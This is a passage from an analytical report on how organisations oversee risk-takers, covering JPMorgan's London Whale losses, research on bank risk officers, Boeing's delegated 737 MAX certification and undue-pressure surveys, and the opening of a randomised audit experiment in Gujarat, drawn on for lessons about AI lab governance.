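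Ali and colleagues found that workers who raised ethical problems took on considerable personal risk, especially those from marginalized backgrounds, because their companies gave them so little formal support. Executives who receive few complaints may therefore be unable to tell whether few things are wrong or complaining is too risky.

Rakova and colleagues found that many organizations acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad press or new regulation. Their interviewees also described unclear accountability and rewards that conflicted with responsible practice. OpenAI's new reviews fit that pattern because they followed a break-in at another company, not an internal warning. But a company that makes large changes after an accident is doing what it should, and interviews can't show how often companies act on warnings that never become public.

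Both studies rely on interviews. People who feel ignored may be more willing to talk, and their accounts could not be checked against the product managers' view of the same launches. Both studies also predate the current AI labs' formal thresholds and advisory groups, which give today's safety staff a written rule to point to when a launch date is close. Most of the interviewees had no such rule.

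## Banks: a trading unit that changed its own risk model, and the effect of strong risk officers

Banks have much older and more detailed rules about risk than AI labs do. They set numerical limits on how much a trading unit may risk and employ risk officers to monitor those limits. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had both in 2012, when one unit lost about $6.2 billion. The unit had exceeded an important limit that January and got back under it by changing the model that measured its risk.

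The unit was the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. A few of its traders in London also dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One of them, Bruno Iksil, made such large trades that the press called him the London Whale. A management task force at the bank published its review of the losses in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a much harsher report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March.

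### What value at risk measures

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. JPMorgan used a one-day VaR at 95% confidence, meaning that losses should exceed the VaR on about one trading day in 20. If a trader's current positions would have lost more than $10 million on five of the last 100 trading days, their VaR is about $10 million. If the trader doubles every position, the VaR rises to about $20 million, so a limit on VaR also limits the size of the bets.

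VaR doesn't show how bad the worst days are. The five large losses could be $11 million each or $500 million each, and the VaR would be the same. It also assumes that the near future will resemble the past. A one-day figure is most useful for positions that a trader can sell quickly, and someone who holds a large part of a small market can't sell quickly without moving the price.

### How the reported risk fell by half

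In late 2011 the London traders made about $400 million on a bet that paid off when American Airlines filed for bankruptcy. The bank's management also wanted CIO to reduce the capital that regulators required for its positions. Selling the derivatives would have been expensive, so the traders bought others that were supposed to offset them. According to the Senate subcommittee, the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

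In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit four days in a row, according to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019). The unit was so large that it also pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Staff expected a new model to lower the figure soon, and Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary limit of $140 million for the bank.

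CIO switched to the new model on January 30. For positions held on January 27, the old model gave a VaR of $132 million and the new one gave $66 million. CIO's ordinary limit was $95 million, so the same positions went from 39% over the limit to 31% under it. The traders then used the extra room to take more risk.

A bank can have good reasons to replace a risk model. CIO's staff thought the old one overstated the risk, and regulators were introducing new standards anyway. But a unit that has just broken a limit will look for faults that make its risk look too high and has little reason to look for faults that make it look too low, so even an honest search will tend to produce a lower risk estimate.

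Other measures gave clear warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of CIO's risk limits and warning levels between January and April. In February another of the bank's models, which estimated extreme losses over a year, produced an estimate of $6.3 billion for the portfolio. CIO staff dismissed the result as "garbage", but it was very close to the actual loss.

The two models measured different things, so a large gap between them wasn't proof of an error. If daily losses are independent and follow a bell curve, a one-day VaR of $66 million at 95% confidence corresponds to a one-year loss of about $2 billion at 99.9%, the level the second model used. The old VaR of $132 million would correspond to about $3.9 billion. The second model also included risks that a one-day measure largely misses, such as defaults. Staff therefore had a reason to investigate the higher estimate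 before rejecting it.

### An error in a spreadsheet

The specialist inside CIO who built the new model reported to a trader. A week before the switch, that trader told him in an email to "keep the pressure on" the people reviewing it. According to the task force, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, the model consisted of several Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data between them by hand.

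The Model Review Group, which was outside CIO, noticed this and some other problems. It approved the model anyway but said that CIO should automate it and fix another significant flaw. CIO never automated it, and the group discovered more errors only after the losses. In *The Importance of Excel* (2013), the law professor James Kwak highlights one of them. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet took the difference between the new rate and the old one and "divided by their sum instead of their average".

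Suppose a rate rises from 100 to 110. The difference is 10 and the average is 105, so the correct change is 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error halves every change calculated this way. If it had affected every position equally, it alone would have halved VaR. The task force couldn't establish how much of the drop in VaR the error caused, partly because it may not have affected every instrument.

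The error need not have been deliberate. Staff had expected the new model to lower VaR, so a much lower figure looked like success. An error that doubled VaR would have stopped the traders at once, and somebody would have checked the formula that day. The bank's task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure and may have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

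A bank can test a VaR model by counting the days when losses exceed the VaR it reports. If losses follow a bell curve and the model reports half the true VaR, this will happen on about one day in five instead of one in 20. Over 30 trading days, that is about six such days instead of one or two, which a reviewer should notice. But the test works only with an accurate record of each day's losses, and CIO's traders had some control over that too.

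### The traders also valued their own positions

Dealers quote a range of prices for credit derivatives of this kind, and a trader values a position somewhere within it. CIO had normally used the middle. According to the Senate subcommittee, the traders began using prices nearer the favourable end of the range in late January, which reduced the losses they reported. By March 16 they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, when middle prices would have shown losses of $593 million.

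When positions are very large, a small change in price within the range of dealers' quotes can hide a lot of money. Suppose dealers quote $99 to $101 for a contract with a face value of $100, and a trader holds contracts with a total face value of $40 billion. Valuing each contract at $100.50 instead of $100 adds $200 million, and both prices are within that range.

CIO's Valuation Control Group checked the traders' prices, but it was tiny and did so only at the end of each month. It belonged to CIO's finance staff, whose chief had only a secondary reporting line to the bank's finance chief. The group accepted most of the traders' March prices because it allowed for a range around each one.

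This is a clear case of measurement capture. The unit's own specialist built the model that predicted its losses, its traders set the prices that determined its reported losses, and its finance department checked those prices. If an outsider had compared the predicted losses with the reported losses, both figures would have come from the unit itself.

In July 2012 JPMorgan lowered its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because it no longer trusted the traders' prices. US prosecutors charged two of Iksil's colleagues in 2013 with hiding losses but dropped the charges in 2017 without a trial. Iksil, who cooperated with the prosecutors, has said he acted on his superiors' instructions.

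### Who could have stopped the trades

Irvin Goldman became CIO's chief risk officer in early 2012. He reported to both the bank's chief risk officer and Ina Drew, the head of CIO. He had little experience in risk management and, as the task force acknowledged, was still learning the job while the traders were building their positions. CIO had long had too few risk staff, and its risk committee rarely met and had no regular members from outside the unit.

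Goldman's connection to the central risk department should have given him some independence, but a new officer who shares an office with the traders will find it hard to challenge a profitable team. JPMorgan's investment bank, which also traded derivatives, had more experienced risk staff and stricter limits. The company evidently knew how to supervise such trading but applied a lower standard to a unit that was meant to invest deposits cautiously.

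Dimon, Drew and the central risk department all had the authority to stop the trades, but until Drew ordered the traders to stop in late March, they mostly responded to breaches by discussing or raising the limits. The limits therefore worked more like tests that a company only tracks than like blocking evaluations, whatever the bank's policies called them.

### What JPMorgan said about it

On April 13, Dimon dismissed press reports about the trades as "a complete tempest in a teapot". In its results that day, the bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for CIO in the first quarter and didn't mention the new model. On May 10, JPMorgan disclosed about $2 billion of losses and said it had gone back to the old model, which gave an average of $129 million for the same quarter.

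Investors complained that the bank should have told them about the change in April. According to the press report quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, its finance chief, Douglas Braunstein, argued in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission that there had been no model change under disclosure law, because the bank had reversed the change by the time it filed its quarterly report in May. That may be a sound reading of the rule on quarterly reports, but it doesn't help someone who bought shares in April after reading that CIO's risk was about half the figure the bank published in May.

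The bank put most of the blame on its Chief Investment Office (CIO). JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the unit's "judgment, execution and escalation" in the first quarter poor. It also admitted that scrutiny hadn't kept up as the portfolio became more complex, and pointed out that an independent group had approved the model. The group did approve it, but without making sure that anyone would make the repairs it needed.

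JPMorgan told the Senate subcommittee that its senior managers had made mistakes but had acted in good faith and never meant to mislead anyone. The subcommittee concluded that the bank had hidden losses, ignored warnings and misinformed investors and regulators. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to four US and British regulators and admitted that it had broken US securities law.

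The bank's account of Dimon's part raises the question of who measures the top executive, because the task force's leader, Michael Cavanagh, was himself a senior executive of the bank. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the task force described its views on Dimon as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The task force did say that he could have tested more thoroughly what his staff told him. A board committee, with its own lawyers and an expert adviser, also investigated and agreed with the task force in substance.

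The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors. The board cited record profits of $21.3 billion as a reason for not cutting his pay further. It also replaced the managers responsible and took back as much pay as its rules allowed from those most closely involved. The bank's pay principles already called for risk-adjusted measures of performance and advice from risk staff when CIO made these trades. Such principles do little if the unit can adjust the measure of risk.

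The board's best change was to require its risk committee's approval before the bank hired or fired the chief risk officer. Management would also have to consult the risk committee on the officer's pay. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive appoints the safety advisers. The board committee also asked for regular reports on new models and broken limits, and directors would have learned of the January change from such reports. Even with these changes, the bank could leave a junior risk officer in an important unit.

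### Whether banks with strong risk officers lose less

One bank's losses can't show whether powerful risk officers generally help. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure this across large US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. They collected information by hand from company filings and combined it into a Risk Management Index. In the version published in the Journal of Finance in 2013, the index draws on six facts:

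- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether that officer is one of its executive officers
- whether the officer is among its five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee has an independent director with banking experience
- whether that committee meets more often than is typical

A bank that gives someone the title of risk officer but keeps that person out of senior management scores low. Pay counts twice because it indicates how highly the bank values the job and how easily the officer can stand up to the head of a trading desk. The last two items measure whether the board members who hear from the officer are informed and active. The index weights each item by how closely it moves with the others.

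The 2010 draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers the 74 largest listed bank holding companies. Those with a high index in 2006, before the crisis, held fewer of the private mortgage securities that later collapsed, traded fewer derivatives, and had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. The published version extends the data to cover 1995 to 2010. Banks with a higher index before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and better profits and share returns. Over the whole period, banks with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

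Tail risk here is the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which is 12 or 13 days. Unlike VaR, it depends on how far the shares fell on those days. The bank's risk staff have no part in calculating it, so it is a better test of their work than anything they report themselves.

Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, found a similar pattern in subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit). They measured a risk manager's power by the manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives. Where that share was higher, borrowers defaulted less often. The lenders had sold many of these loans to investors, so they kept the fees for making the loans but bore little of the loss when borrowers defaulted. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that such lenders will neglect loan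 quality, and a well-paid risk manager may have partly corrected this.

### Careful banks may simply hire stronger risk officers

These results could arise even if risk officers had no effect. Suppose half of all banks are careful and lose 2% of their loans in a crisis, while the others lose 6%, whether or not they have a strong risk officer. Suppose also that 80% of the careful banks have a strong risk officer, compared with 20% of the others. Banks with strong officers will then lose 2.8% on average and the rest 5.2%, so the officers would appear to prevent nearly half the losses.

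Ellul and Yerramilli deal with part of this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years. If a bank has always been careful, that can't explain why its risk fell after it promoted its risk officer. They also control for the bank's size, its profitability, several features of its business, its governance, and how strongly the chief executive's pay depends on performance. Another test allows for past risk affecting present controls, as when a bank hires a powerful risk officer after a bad year. The link between the index and lower risk remained.

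These methods can't rule out a change in the bank's attitude that affects both the risk officer's standing and the bank's risk-taking. A cautious new chief executive might promote the risk officer and stop buying mortgage securities in the same month, in which case the buying would have stopped even without the promotion. The methods could also understate a risk officer's effect, because a bank that plans to expand into dangerous markets may hire a strong risk officer first.

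The crisis-year results also come from a single crisis. Mortgage securities caused much of the damage, so any group of banks that happened to avoid them would look well managed. JPMorgan came through 2008 in better shape than most large US banks, then lost billions in a unit with weak risk staff. An index for the whole bank wouldn't have revealed that weakness.

A change in US law offers a stronger test. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to rules requiring listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported directly to both the chief executive and that committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, compares how risk changed at banks that already met these requirements and at banks that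 had to change to meet them. It finds that neither the committee nor the officer had a detectable effect on risk.

This null result deserves considerable weight because a law that forces banks to act removes much of the problem of careful banks choosing strong officers. It doesn't contradict the earlier studies, though, because the law couldn't make banks respect the officers they appointed. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* suggests that banks may have treated the requirements as a nuisance, and it cites a possibility raised by Ellul and Yerramilli, that banks may appoint risk managers who have no real influence. Banks may also have already managed risk adequately under a different job title.

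Who the chief risk officer reports to may matter more than whether a bank has one. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The earlier objection applies here too, since careful boards may ask for direct reports. But the finding fits the London Whale case, where there were warnings but most did not reach the board.

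*Risk governance*, a later study of US bank holding companies, examined whether boards had adopted risk appetite practices, which set out how much risk a bank is willing to take. Banks that adopted them after regulators intervened performed significantly better, and the practices were strongly associated with tail risk. A board that sets its limits in advance can more easily refuse a trading unit that asks for more. But banks differed in when and how fully they adopted the practices, and better-run banks may have adopted them first.

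Together, the studies make it fairly likely that a risk officer with high rank, good pay and access to the board reduces losses. They give little reason to expect that creating the post alone would help much. Nobody has randomly assigned strong risk officers to banks, as researchers have done with independent pollution auditors.

### Three lines that used the same numbers

Many banks divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement they call the three lines of defence. The business units are the first line, because traders and lenders have to manage the risks they take. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits, check models and challenge the business. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, promoted this arrangement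 in a 2013 paper.

This arrangement keeps traders responsible for their own positions, while people with a different boss judge how well the traders control them. But each group can also assume that another will catch a problem. The traders can treat risk as the second line's job, and the second line can approve a doubtful model, expecting audit to follow up.

Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards said in 2013 that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities, and that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. In *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) add that the second line often lacks independence and expertise. They propose treating outside auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line that works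 closely with internal audit.

Adding lines of defense helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose each of three lines catches 70% of serious problems. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2.7% of problems get past all three (0.3³). If they all make the same mistake because they rely on the same faulty figure, 30% get past. At JPMorgan, the traders, risk officers and senior managers all looked at a VaR from CIO's spreadsheets and at losses based on the traders' prices.

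Internal audit criticized the London unit's controls in a report at the end of March 2012, after the traders had built most of the portfolio. A roughly annual audit is too slow for a portfolio that triples in a quarter. A second-line team could have caught the problem much sooner by pricing the positions itself each week and running the old and new VaR models side by side for a few months.

In 2020 the Institute of Internal Auditors dropped the word "defence" from its model, put more emphasis on cooperation between the lines, and said that independence doesn't mean isolation. Risk staff need to talk to traders to understand what they are doing, but a risk officer who depends on the traders for information, and on the traders' manager for a good review, may gradually come to see the portfolio as they do. JPMorgan's board committee asked internal audit to hire people with risk expertise and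 to examine the risk department more systematically, so that someone outside the unit could tell when this had happened.

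## Boeing: employees who certified their employer's aircraft

About 1,000 Boeing employees judge their colleagues' work on behalf of the US government. Like the risk staff in a bank's second line of defence, they check people they work alongside, but their approval also has legal force. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, and the FAA lets these employees approve most of the evidence. Boeing is under tighter control than AI developers, who sign off on their own launches, but it pays many of the people who exercise that control.

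The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two flights. Both times, false sensor readings set off flight-control software called MCAS, which forced the nose down. Boeing's staff had concluded before certification that such a failure could be catastrophic if pilots reacted slowly.

### Who appoints, pays and supervises them

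Congress has let aviation regulators delegate work since the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). Congress ordered this report by outside and government experts after the crashes. Under a 2005 rule, an experienced company can apply for an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it run a unit of employees who act for the FAA. Boeing received its authorization in 2009.

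Suppose Boeing's engineers redesign a fuel pump and write a report to show that it meets the FAA's rules. The FAA team that oversees Boeing decides whether to examine the report itself or delegate the review. If the team delegates it, a member of Boeing's ODA unit checks the report and approves or rejects it for the FAA. The unit member must act independently of Boeing while doing this.

Boeing selects, pays and supervises the unit's members. Since 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member. Companies' own units have routinely handled more than 90% of the certification work on large airliner projects for decades, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

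The FAA delegates partly because the people who best understand a new wing usually work for the company that designed it, and partly because it lacks the staff to do everything itself. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency was struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Delegation also saves time, because a design team can get an answer from a nearby colleague instead of waiting for a government engineer. The inspector general also acknowledged the FAA's historically excellent safety record, much of which the agency built while delegating heavily.

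The conflict is strongest when one person does both jobs. Boeing often asked its most senior engineers to work out cheaper ways of showing that a design met the rules. Some of them were also unit members, so they could end up approving a method they had invented to save the company money.

### The pilot who reacts in four seconds

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS read the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air from only one of two sensors, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in ordinary flight.

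A Boeing design document from March 2016 shows how staff assessed this danger. The document is in the record of an October 2019 House hearing, published on the US government site govinfo. In simulator tests, pilots typically took about four seconds to react when MCAS moved the stabilizer by mistake, and staff rated the failure "hazardous". Staff rated it "catastrophic" if a pilot took more than 10 seconds, because the pilot could no longer stop the aircraft from going too fast.

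The rating affected the design because FAA rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophic rating would have made it very hard to justify using one sensor. Boeing avoided that problem on paper by planning for the typical pilot.

A typical reaction time is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a bad sensor sets off MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, and one crew in 100 takes longer than 10 seconds to respond. That gives one catastrophe every 10 million flight hours, 100 times the rate of one per billion hours that the FAA generally uses as its standard for catastrophic failures.

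The 2016 document also expanded MCAS. In earlier tests, staff had assumed it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.65 degrees. The new limit at low speed was 2.5 degrees, nearly four times as much. After rating a full movement at low speed as minor in the simulator, staff reviewed their earlier ratings and left them unchanged.

At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS took about nine seconds to move the stabilizer the full 2.5 degrees. If a pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could start again from the new position, but the document's list of failures didn't include repeated activation. On Lion Air flight 610, the first to crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

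The same aircraft had survived the same fault the day before. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it. A safety assessment can rely on pilots' reactions only if the pilots understand the fault.

### The promise of no simulator training

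Boeing rated the failure "hazardous" on the assumption that pilots were trained to recognize it, but its sales campaign depended on giving them as little training as possible. Boeing told airlines that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a computer course. It had reportedly agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. On 200 aircraft, that would have cost Boeing $200 million, plus any sales lost to Airbus.

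In a May 2015 memo, also in the govinfo record, the FAA's own training specialists wrote that Boeing had argued for three years that it couldn't meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on crew training. The specialists expected a computer course to be insufficient. They listed six new features or groups of features that might require a simulator or other hands-on practice, but MCAS wasn't among them.

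The FAA's own staff later accepted the computer course, so delegation can't be the whole explanation. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it left the FAA with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. A regulator that reviews a small share of the documents has to know which ones deserve its attention, and it depends on the manufacturer for much of that knowledge.

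Democratic staff on the House committee blamed Boeing more directly, writing that it had withheld crucial information from the FAA and airlines and concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation", meaning the divided loyalties of delegated employees, among the staff's five main factors. The committee's Republicans called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the inspector general, who has no party role, also criticized the oversight of Boeing's unit.

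Boeing included the warning about slow pilots in a presentation to the FAA seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *In five-hour grilling over 737 MAX crashes, House panel reveals Boeing memos*. Boeing had decided that pilots could cope, and the MAX kept flying until the second crash. Better reporting by unit members would have given the FAA more time to act, but the agency might still have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots.

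### What the 2016 survey found

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted for the regulator. The House committee wrote that 39% "believed they had experienced undue pressure". According to Boeing's slides, reproduced in the hearing record, the 39% agreed with a milder statement, that they encountered situations in which they perceived "potential undue pressure".

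Of the survey's 523 respondents, about 204 said they had perceived pressure. Boeing's slides give no response rate, but if the unit had about 1,000 members, as it did in 2019, roughly half answered, and at least about a fifth of the unit had perceived pressure. Most of the 204 had perceived it only once or a few times. About 6% of all respondents had perceived it several times or frequently.

In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of having two roles. They also said the pressure often came from more senior managers, while their direct managers tended to understand the problem, so giving them a new direct manager would leave much of the pressure in place.

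When asked about the survey, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. But 29% were worried about the consequences of doing so. He acknowledged that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but said it "never, never takes priority over safety". John Hamilton, then chief engineer of the commercial aircraft division, said that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat unit members and that the FAA had audited and agreed with its response.

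The FAA's interviews partly support Hamilton. Between August 2016 and January 2017, the agency spoke to about 50 unit members and found no case of undue pressure that Boeing had failed to address. But the members may not have spoken freely. If they resembled the survey's respondents, about 15 of the 50 were afraid of what might happen if they reported something.

Boeing also gave managers good advice for fixing this in the same slides. It told them to have other people prepare the evidence that a unit member would later approve, and to consider having unit members report to managers independent of the aircraft project. Boeing made the second change across the unit in 2021, after both crashes.

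Outside the unit, a warning could reach the top of the company and still have little effect. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the MAX factory, urged Boeing to halt production because exhausted staff were working out of sequence to meet delivery targets, but Boeing didn't slow down. After retiring, he wrote to every member of the board in February 2019 and received no reply. The House committee later found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash, but the board didn't know that when he wrote.

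### Repairing the system, from 2019 to 2022

Boeing and Congress changed the arrangement in stages.

- In 2019 Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee. It also had all the company's engineers report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive, and opened an online channel called Speak Up for confidential complaints.
- In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It bans managers at manufacturers from interfering with unit members' work for the FAA and protects their right to contact the agency directly. It also requires the FAA to provide them with expert advisers.
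- In 2021 Boeing moved the administration of the unit away from the design engineers and business divisions. It also appointed a chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer.
- In 2022 Boeing appointed an ombudsperson for unit members. By then it had grouped those who did the most certification work under supervisors with regulatory experience, and the FAA had assigned every unit member a named contact.

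The FAA didn't consider the problem solved. In June 2022 it renewed Boeing's authorization for three years instead of the usual five, and asked for better protection against pressure. The year before, Boeing had agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

Surveys suggest that the changes helped. The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from Aviation Week.

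| Survey | Response | Perceived pressure or interference | Worried about retaliation or other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 523 people, rate not published | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

Reported interference fell by about 65% between 2019 and 2022, while worry about retaliation fell by only 35%. In 2022 more people feared punishment for reporting interference than had encountered interference. Fear may have fallen more slowly partly because people remember how their company treated a colleague five years ago. The difference is also consistent with Boeing having done more to change who could pressure unit members during an approval than who could affect their careers afterwards.

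The surveys are not fully comparable, because Boeing ran the earlier ones itself, while an outside firm, Integrity Lab, ran the 2022 survey and developed its questions with the FAA. The new law, extra training and the new reporting line also arrived close together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

### What the expert panel found in 2024

The FAA's expert panel spent a year examining Boeing, reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analyzing seven surveys and conducting over 250 interviews. It concluded that the reorganization had made interference and retaliation harder but had not ruled them out, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A furlough ranking helps decide who loses work first when the company cuts back.

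For some engineers, the move was only "on paper". They had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure. Some unit members told the panel that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments without being asked.

The panel found a similar weakness in Boeing's annual audit of its unit members, which checks how well they perform their work for the FAA. An engineer's company supervisor, who could influence the engineer's pay and career, took part in the audit. A supervisor who wanted an approval didn't need to mention it during the certification work, because the engineer would know that the audit and the pay review were coming.

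Suppose an engineer in the unit who earns $150,000 refuses to approve a test and then gets a raise two percentage points lower than it would have been. The engineer loses $3,000 in the first year and a similar amount in every later year, because future raises build on the lower salary. The engineer would struggle to prove retaliation, since the manager can say the raise reflects ordinary performance. A ban on interference works much better against threats, because they leave emails and witnesses.

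The same fear weakened Boeing's reporting channels. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their own managers. But the panel couldn't confirm that Boeing recorded and resolved those reports systematically, and a manager might have to investigate a complaint from within their own reporting chain. Employees often weren't told what had happened to their reports, which gave them little reason to file another.

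Unit members also needed the FAA's support and didn't always get it. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the unit member, without consulting either. Direct access to the FAA therefore helps unit members only if the person they reach can affect the decision.

The panel relied mainly on interviews, so it couldn't say how common retaliation was, and neither could Boeing. When the panel asked Boeing for measures of whether its reforms were working, the company didn't provide any. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

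The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider whether excluding non-members from the annual audit would better protect members of the ODA unit. Boeing could go further and let the unit's own managers set members' raises, promotions and furlough rankings, without input from managers of the projects those members assess. However, engineers who never work on a project may lose the expertise that justified delegation. Boeing could reduce that risk by rotating engineers through the unit for several years at a time, if it also prevented managers of any project they had held up from deciding their next assignment.

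### Executive pay and the return of delegation

Boeing's executives also had only a small financial stake in safety. In the company's 2022 annual bonus, product safety contributed 5 points to a final score of 116% of the target, so about $43,000 of a $1 million bonus would have come from that measure. A separate long-term award required executives to complete safety training, but completing it doesn't show whether they later supported an engineer who delayed a project.

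In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. That March, Boeing told staff that safety and quality would determine 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division. This is a far stronger incentive, but Boeing produces many of the figures used to calculate the bonuses, so a factory could earn them by recording fewer defects instead of improving its work. The new formula also doesn't specify who ranks an engineer who refuses to approve a design.

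The FAA has been giving Boeing back some of the authority it had withdrawn. In July 2026 it said that Boeing could again certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Scripps News, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety*, 2026). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). This authority covers the certificate that each newly built aircraft needs before it can fly. It doesn't cover approval of a new design, the stage at which Boeing and the FAA misjudged MCAS.

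*FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026) reports that by November the Transportation Department's inspector general had opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers. The auditors could test the panel's concern about pay by comparing the raises of unit members who had refused an approval with those of similar colleagues who hadn't. If 100 of 1,000 members had refused one, and raises typically varied by 1.5 percentage points, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of just under half a percentage point.

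## Changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

A company that hires an outside auditor avoids Boeing's problem of employees judging their own employer. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who finds too much. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists took that power away from some factories, chosen at random, and left it with others. The random choice makes the result much stronger evidence than the comparisons between banks with powerful risk officers and banks with weak ones.

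### An audit that cost less than the measurements

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the experiment. In response, the state's High Court ordered yearly audits of factories with a high potential for pollution. Each factory hired a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

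The rules were strict on paper. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also disqualify an auditor who filed false reports.

Audit prices suggested that the rules weren't working. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the usual price, an auditor could make a profit only by skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

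### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most made textiles. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers and the regulator put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
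- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
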